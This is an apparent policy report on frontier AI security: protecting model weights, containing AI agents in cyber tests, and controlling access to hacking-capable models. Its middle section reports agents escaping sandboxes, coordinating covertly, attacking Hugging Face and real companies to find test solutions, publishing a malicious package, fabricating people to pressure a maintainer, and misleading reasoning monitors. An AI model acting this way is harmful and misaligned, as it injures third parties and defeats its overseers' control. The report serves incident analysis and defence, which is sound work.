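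The scores date from 2024, before models could write browser exploits. In the ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview exploited known browser flaws for roughly $1,400 each, so an OC2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for about seven. Those flaws already had patches, and finding a new one costs more, but a lone hacker with a strong model may now deserve a score closer to OC3's 4 than to the 2 that RAND gave. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so each level requires more measures as attackers' tools improve. A developer that has implemented everything on the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer meet that level.

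### The SL5 Standard and its head start

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data-center companies. The March version is a preliminary draft. The web edition, updated on 4 June 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families.

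The SL5 Standard's controls are additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organizations already use, so a company that follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. For example, NIST's catalogue includes a requirement that two people approve certain actions, but each organization chooses which ones. The SL5 Standard specifies that these actions must include operations on the most sensitive weights, and that one of the two people must have the highest internal clearance.

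This first version mainly covers requirements that take years to meet. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished building or a security feature to a chip already in production. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months, so a developer would have to decide well before a model needed SL5.

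Under the draft, research takes place on a network with no outside connection. The weights are kept in even more isolated "enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building. Every program must be tested and digitally signed before it can run in an enclave. Large transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected rooms, and they escort everyone else.

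Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can catch spies sent by a state, and suggest that governments may have to help. They also report that current AI chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the server's main processor, and commercial hardware isn't designed to resist attackers who can physically tamper with it. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, but their involvement doesn't commit either company to SL5.

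### What developers promise, and what they seem to achieve

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to protect weights in all but one (Naver's) of the 12 safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. Eight policies also included conditions for halting development. The three best-known developers differed in how clearly their 2025 policies named the attackers they meant to stop.

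| Developer | Commitment in 2025 | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A security standard called ASL-3, which the company said it had implemented | Most attackers, but not states that specifically target the company or certain insiders |
| OpenAI | Security controls for models rated High, and additional safeguards during development for Critical ones | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | A recommended level for each dangerous capability | Roughly those of SL2 to SL4 |

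Anthropic's ASL-3 makes an exception for insiders, but RAND's SL3 covers them, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, which makes its policy easier to compare, but described its security levels as recommendations.

Anthropic has since replaced its 2025 policy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a spring 2026 commentary, points to the security goals Anthropic has published for roughly the next year. Anthropic also reported in February that it allowed only approved programs to run, an SL4 measure, and that it limited outgoing data. It enforced the data limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware. The commentary describes the details of OpenAI's additional safeguards for Critical models as vague or missing. OpenAI has since classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

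The same commentary estimates that frontier developers are at about SL3. This is one outsider's judgement, with no published audit to check it against, and the lapses that the commentary lists give some reason to doubt it. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company later accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. No weights leaked in either case, but both were ordinary mistakes that RAND's SL2 measures, such as monitoring system settings and training staff about configuration errors, should help prevent. A company can have some SL4 protections and still make SL2 mistakes, so a single level may overstate its security.

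### The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that they met in a private Discord chat group and that one of them worked for an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used this person's credentials, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

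Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had gone further or affected its own systems.

As far as is known, the group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access. Anthropic could not have done so if the group had copied the weights. Encrypted storage and limits on outgoing data would have made no difference, because the group needed only the model's ordinary answers.

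The case is still relevant to weight security. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its cyber capabilities, and people with no reported hacking skill got past the restriction on the first day. RAND gives even amateurs a score of 3 for using exposed credentials, and its SL3 benchmark requires suppliers' security to match the developer's. If a contractor's login had led to a machine that held the weights, the result could have been much worse.

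### The cost to research

Security slows research when it takes away access that researchers use every day. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. SL5 could slow research even more. Developers may want to spread a training run over several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits on data transfer might make this impossible.

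Better interfaces can remove some of this burden, because most researchers need to run experiments on a model, not copy it. Developers could also limit the stronger security to their most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes protection against at least OC4 attackers for internal models that are riskier than the developer's best public one, such as versions without safety training or with extra training in hacking. Few employees should need such models, so the rest of the company could work much as before.

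A developer that accepts slower research on its own may still fall behind rivals that don't. The 2025 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all left room for weaker safeguards if competitors went ahead without comparable ones. Each company's commitment therefore depends on its confidence that the others will maintain their safeguards, which is a good argument for common rules but a weak one for delaying the easier measures. RAND (2024) listed central storage, fewer authorized people, hardened interfaces and insider programs among its urgent priorities, and thought that developers could achieve most of the list within about a year.

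### Whether SL5 is possible

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could build SL5 facilities for running finished models with proven technology. In this design, data passes through devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction, and engineers prove mathematically that the most important components behave as intended.

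The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different uses. RAND's 2024 conclusion was about models that interact with the internet. The new design has limited connectivity and fixed software, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not work for a public chatbot or for training the next model. The facility is still a design, and RAND's next step is detailed planning and prototypes, so nobody has yet shown that it would withstand an attack by a determined state.

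Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. Because the experts disagree so widely, a developer can't promise that SL5 would work. But protection can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority (OC5) ones. SL4 would leave a developer exposed only to the OC5 operations, and a state would have to give up another top priority to use one to attempt the theft.

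### Open-weight models that catch up

Protecting a model makes little sense if anyone can download an equally good one. RAND accepts that the right level of protection depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are already available, and that guarding copies of a published model has no value. Open-weight models can already find and exploit some real software flaws.

Weight protection therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it. Suppose open-weight models are nine months behind the best closed one. If the closed model stays secure, browser makers have nine months to search their code with it and send out fixes before attackers have anything as good. A substation that takes 18 months to install an update is still exposed for the last nine. Protection matters most for the newest models, and a developer can relax it once open-weight models catch up. Until then,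 SL4 seems justified for a model that can build exploits against well-defended software, even if the lead is short.

Rivals can also catch up by learning how a developer trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of this knowledge can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen. RAND lists 44 attack vectors for it, compared with 38 for weights. Protecting the weights still slows down a state that steals a training method, because the state needs data, computing power and time to train its own model. But if a developer's methods leak, its lead will be shorter than it expects.

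### Concentration of power

Strong protection also leaves control of the best models with a few companies, and perhaps with the governments that help vet their staff. Open weights give more people that control. NTIA notes that users can run an open-weight model without sharing data with its developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. A hospital or utility might want to use such a model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to an AI company.

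Theft gives the model to whoever is able to steal it, most likely a state or a criminal group, and they have little reason to share it with hospitals. Securing the weights is also a separate decision from restricting use. A company can guard its weights at SL4 and still sell access to the model to every water utility that wants it, or publish the weights later.

This separation does not hold at SL5. On a network with no outside connection, only the people inside can use the model, and the strict clearances and constant monitoring could discourage employees from reporting misconduct. The SL5 Standard is mainly intended for developers close to automating AI research, who would earn more from using their models internally than from serving customers. The public would know little about what such a model could do, and a utility couldn't use it to check its own software.

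## What should developers do to keep AI agents inside their test environments?

Besides protecting model weights from theft, a developer has to stop its own agents from leaving the systems it tests them in. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in hacking tests had acted against real companies or people, though none had told its agents to do so.

### Why hacking tests run without the usual safeguards

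A released model normally refuses to write an exploit for a pump controller. Classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, block many of the requests it would accept. If the model refuses during a test, the tester learns that a safeguard worked, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. Developers need to know what the model could do to decide how strong the safeguards must be, so they switch the classifiers off for these tests.

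The sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in which the agent works, then has to prevent harm almost by itself. Hacking tests also put it under unusual strain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Suppose an agent has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking out in any one run. Over 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed in July, the chance of at least one breakout is still about 76%:

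1 − 0.99999¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁶ ≈ 0.76

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents taking the ExploitGym test in July attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from an internal package service that had one. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to exchange messages, although each was supposed to work alone. They then looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face.

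Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. The agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

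Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team got an alert about its own systems on 19 July. It connected the two events and told Hugging Face the next day, and it published a first account on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, then restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

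The outside review does not cover the decisions made in May and June, which matter most for preventing another incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, all in test environments that Irregular had built. Each agent had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the agents they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

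In the first case, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's main public software registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

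Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It notified the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organizations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious as these four.

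US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This seems a fair criticism of the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, since the company generally checked only a sample of its test records after the runs had finished.

### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

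In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted but acknowledged that in several cases this was only because people were vigilant.

| Tester | How the agents reached the internet | How the tester found out | From attack to discovery | From discovery to publication |
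|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a permitted service | Security alert, then contact with Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three cases | A connection left open by mistake | Review of old records | Up to about 3 months | 6 days |
| AISI | A connection left open on purpose | Security alert about outgoing data | Up to 3 days | 7 days |

### Would better configuration have been enough?

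In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developer wants). The company still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It is probably right, and cutting off internet access would also have prevented AISI's incident.

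OpenAI, by contrast, had tested its sandbox. The agents got out through flaws in the package service that nobody knew about, and no setting could have corrected them. A better design might have left out the service, which OpenAI has since removed from that environment. But agents need some software to work with, and any of it may also contain unknown flaws.

Configuration errors will also happen again. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found that its models had used various sandbox configuration mistakes, though none had led to an external compromise. What an agent does when it finds an opening therefore matters too, and the later evidence on this is worse than Anthropic's first report suggested.

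Anthropic restarted its models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model, which had stopped on its own in the real incident, continued in most reruns, so it had stopped at least partly by chance.

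Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

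Training probably explains some of this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the model learns to cheat if cheating scores well. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could score well, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model.

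Impossible tasks make agents more likely to leave their test environments. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. At AISI, faulty instructions made some agents conclude that they could solve the exercise only by going out of bounds. But agents there also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it, so fixing the tasks would not have been enough to keep them inside.

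### Isolation and limited access

Anthropic now requires hacking tests to run without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI has put two separate network barriers around its riskiest work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so that if one fails, the other still blocks access to the internet. AISI will allow internet access when a test needs it, but staff must justify it each time, and the institute is building controls to restrict what agents can reach.

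Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access it needs. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential for the package service, which let agents write files as well as download them. The agents needed no other access to create the first message board. With separate, read-only credentials, they could still have downloaded software but would have had to find a flaw before they could leave each other notes.

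Isolation and least privilege are established security practice, as when a plant puts a firewall between its controllers and its office computers. Treating one's own test subject as the attacker is new. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it admits that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

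### Checks on contractors and on the tests themselves

Anthropic and Irregular each failed to notice that the connection was open. A developer can reduce this risk by trying to reach an outside address from the contractor's sandbox before each series of runs. The test takes seconds and works even if both companies have misunderstood the arrangement.

Checking suppliers is also an old practice, but Anthropic's new rules for partners still leave much of the checking to the partners themselves. Its agreement with METR allows a more independent review, giving METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. But that review comes after the incidents, and there is no sign yet of a similar inspection before tests begin.

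Anthropic has also adopted two rules that ordinary software testing doesn't need. Testers must confirm that every exercise has a legitimate solution, and they must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead an agent to treat every real company it finds as part of the exercise.

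### Monitoring and the authority to stop a run

Security teams have long monitored their systems for unusual activity, which is how both OpenAI and AISI found out. OpenAI's alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials for its package service, and AISI's flagged data leaving a test system. Developers are now adding monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning about this one.

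Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's mistaken claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A monitor that checks only network connections avoids this problem.

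False alarms are another difficulty. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of 141,006 runs, it produces about 141 false alarms, which is manageable. At 5% it produces about 7,050, and tired reviewers may start to dismiss alarms. Anthropic has already seen reviewers wrongly dismiss automatic warnings about flawed training environments.

OpenAI's response on 27 June showed that an alert is of little use if nobody is willing to act on it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its plan also calls for clear rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. Emergency shutdown authority is normal in chemical plants but new to most AI research.

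Thirty minutes may be too long to take to shut agents down. On 11 July, agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face and were sharing the company's production credentials with each other 29 minutes later. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. A complete shutdown can be hard even over several days. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

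### Telling the victims

Prompt notice is standard practice after a breach because victims have to change stolen credentials and look for anything the intruder left behind. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to give notice after identifying its first three cases. AISI told GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project, before publishing its report.

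These delays were fairly short, but they began only when the tester discovered the attack. The three-day delay mattered much less to the owners of the systems that installed Mythos 5's package than the months in which Anthropic did not know about the attack. Better monitoring would therefore help victims more than a stricter deadline for notices.

### Pauses, and a written case before training resumes

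Both companies also halted some of their work. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models. By 31 August most of that training had resumed, but some environments still needed review or a better monitor. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and held back its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

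A safety case would make the conditions for such a restart explicit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for both the development of advanced AI systems, including training, and their deployment.

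Before a large training run, the developer might have to argue in writing that agents can't reach the internet even if one service fails, that monitors will catch an attempt to reach it, and that someone on duty can stop the run. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of supervised escape attempts. Someone outside the team that wants to start the run should decide whether the argument is sound.

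A safety case can be wrong, so it should list the observations that would invalidate it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the attack, and a safety case written in May might have cited those tests as proof that the sandbox was secure. If it had also listed any unauthorized use of the package service as invalidating, staff would have had to stop the run when the alert came on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

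## Who should be given models with strong cyber capabilities?

A developer that has secured its weights and contained its agents still has to decide who may use a model that can find and exploit software flaws. In 2026, developers took four approaches: choosing a few partners, checking each applicant, releasing the model to everyone with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and publishing the weights.

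| Form of release | Who decides on access | What the developer checks | What the developer can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named partners | The developer | The organization's role in critical software | Requests to the model |
| Verified users | The developer, sometimes with a government | Identity, type of work and account security | Requests, with exemptions for some customers |
| General release | Anyone in a supported country can sign up | Each request, using classifiers | Requests to the model |
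| Open weights | Anyone can download the model | Nothing | Nothing |

### Partners chosen by the developer

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the Mythos Preview model to search their own software and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it lacked safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse.

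The announcement included no application process for companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that suppliers of industrial systems were among those frustrated, because the first members were mainly large technology and finance companies.

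On 2 June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare, to its cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). For the previous eight weeks, many of the companies that could fix a flaw in a substation had to work with weaker models.

### Verified users

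In October, Anthropic began moving from hand-picking members to taking applications. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models with fewer blocked requests.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
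| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main checks | Identity and a description of the work | Evidence of professional security testing | Authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage. Most utilities belong in the Defense tier, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, the top tier. Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for current models.

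The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing an organization. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious if the organization's customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies.

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of its Daybreak products and has two tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol for defensive work. Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced security testing and is generally needed to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires further approval. Reduced refusals are off by default, so the ordinary safeguards still apply to an approved user's everyday requests.

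The two programs have different rules on how approved organizations can use the models to help their customers. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak users to extend their access to customers, and refers companies that want to do so to a separate partner program. Anthropic lets approved security firms work for customers if the firm's own staff run the model and the customer receives only the finished results. This could help a small waterworks that has no security staff.

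### General release and open weights

Under general release, safeguards screen each request without checking the user's profession. Anthropic's general models will look for flaws in a user's source code and help fix them, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's program, Anthropic blocks two categories of work by default. Verified users can get the block lifted for the first, which covers work with a clear defensive purpose, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it. The second, which includes ransomware development, stays blocked for everyone.

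A classifier can't reliably tell who owns a piece of code. An attacker can download libIEC61850, the substation library, and present it as their own product's code. General safeguards therefore do more to stop people from building exploits than from finding flaws in open-source software. They also obstruct legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, a company executive told Axios that the model's conservative settings might divert some legitimate security tasks to other models.

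A developer that publishes weights gives up even this control. The Chinese company Z.ai announced in August that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help agents develop exploits. Stricter safeguards might not last long, because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove them.

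### What deployers have to do

Developers first check an applicant's identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Companies supply their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence that Anthropic can verify independently, such as being listed as an organization that may assign CVE numbers. These checks establish who applicants are, but not what they will do later. Verification can also go wrong, as when an error in OpenAI's process meant it had to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue and ask them to apply again.

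The deployer then has to protect approved accounts, which are valuable to anyone who would fail the checks. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Anthropic's access keys for the Defense tier expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer accept such keys. If an organization exceeds its user limit for the Red Team or Specialized tier, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. Anthropic can enforce rules like these automatically, but it relies on the organization's own assurance for others, such as background checks on staff.

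Anthropic normally keeps data from verified users so that automated systems and human reviewers can monitor for misuse. These records may describe unfixed flaws in a customer's products, which makes them worth stealing. Some customers are exempt from data storage, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the records in their own cloud systems. These arrangements protect customers, but misuse is harder to investigate if the developer has no record of what happened.

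Finally, the deployer must be able to suspend an account. OpenAI can withdraw a person's approval if they no longer have a qualifying security key, and that person must then verify their identity again. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Quick suspension limits the damage from a stolen account, but mistakes are hard to challenge. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

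A partner's security matters too, as became clear when a contractor's login was used to reach Mythos Preview. The most detailed public work on this problem is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British security institute RUSI. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The framework rates seven categories of risk, such as model theft and stolen credentials, for six kinds of access, from sending questions to a model to inspecting its internals. It assigns each safeguard to the developer, the outside organization or both.

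Hurel and colleagues wrote the framework for outside evaluators of closed models, but much of it also applies to companies that use a model to search their own software. For a partner that can only send requests, the main dangers are stolen logins and accounts that stay open too long. One of the framework's principles is to limit access in time. For example, a contractor's account could expire when the project ends, so that nobody can use it afterwards. Making someone responsible for each safeguard may also prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular, which left test agents connected to the internet.

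### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Access controls, like weight protection, lose value once anyone can download an equally capable model. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on known browser-engine flaws. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. If both models made 410 attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much roughly 40% of the time, so the test can't show which is better.

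The gap had closed quickly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites CAISI results on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, released in June, scored only 21.4. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new version more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai used the same base model for both, and all the gains came from further training. An open-weight model that seems safely behind can therefore catch up without a new base model, and perhaps someone other than its developer could do the training.

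GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced partners' access to Mythos Preview. Estimates of the general lag depend on what is compared.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and the best US models, according to CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and a US model with similar cyber skills | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and a US model with similar overall skills | About 6 months |
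| Estimates by AISI and the research group Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on 12 security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10.0) |
| First documented use to find real flaws unattended, with most reports correct | About 10 months |
| The same, with expert precision | About 14 months |

The shortest estimates come from matching the best open-weight model at the time to the US model it most resembles. The eight-month figure is an average over many models and tests, so it includes open-weight models that were further behind than GLM-5.3. The estimates also depend on which skill is measured, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the US models in hacking than in general ability. The longest estimates depend on when someone tried a model on real software and published the results. Lbath and colleagues treat these as upper limits, because a model may have had the ability for months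 before then.

GLM-5.3's lag is several weeks longer if counted from March, when some Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview. For planning, the more cautious assumption is that attackers will have a Mythos-like exploit builder after four months. But GLM-5.3 matched a model from the spring on one kind of task, and by September GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Mythos Preview at exploiting browser-engine flaws. Restricting Astra could therefore still deny attackers a considerable advantage.

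### Did early access help defenders?

Mosk's working paper is the best evidence so far on what Glasswing achieved. Mosk compared changes after the launch at 13 member firms with those at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. Members' vulnerability disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times the expected number. Members took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them.

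The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, and the share fell because members disclosed more flaws. For example, if a firm went from disclosing 1,000 flaws to disclosing 2,800, and attackers exploited 14 each time, the share would fall from 1.4% to 0.5%. The result is good news mainly because attackers didn't take advantage of the extra disclosures. It can't show whether some of those flaws would otherwise have led to attacks later.

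Mosk's comparison also has limits as evidence for restricted release. The Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that these rules changed around the launch. More importantly, the study measures what members gained from having the model, not what the public gained from others not having it. Measuring that would require comparing Glasswing with a general release of the same model, which never happened.

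Nobody has measured an effect of access controls on misuse, and Lbath and colleagues grade the evidence for them as weak. Such evidence is hard to collect because a developer doesn't know what a rejected attacker does next. Public records show that more people can now find flaws. CVE records from January to October 2026 credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams with no earlier credits. These people reported the flaws they found, but better public tools probably help attackers in the same way.

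### Who is left out

The excluded firms did get some indirect help. Independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They evidently moved to software that Mythos Preview had not searched. But the ban on Chinese firms also affects people elsewhere, since companies such as Lenovo and Huawei sell worldwide.

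Industrial security firms have gradually joined Glasswing. Nozomi Networks planned to use Glasswing's models to search its own platform for flaws. Dragos, which sells a platform that protects power grids and water systems, has also joined. It points out that most work on AI vulnerability discovery has been on office systems. Making these security products safer is useful, but it doesn't fix flaws in the controllers they protect.

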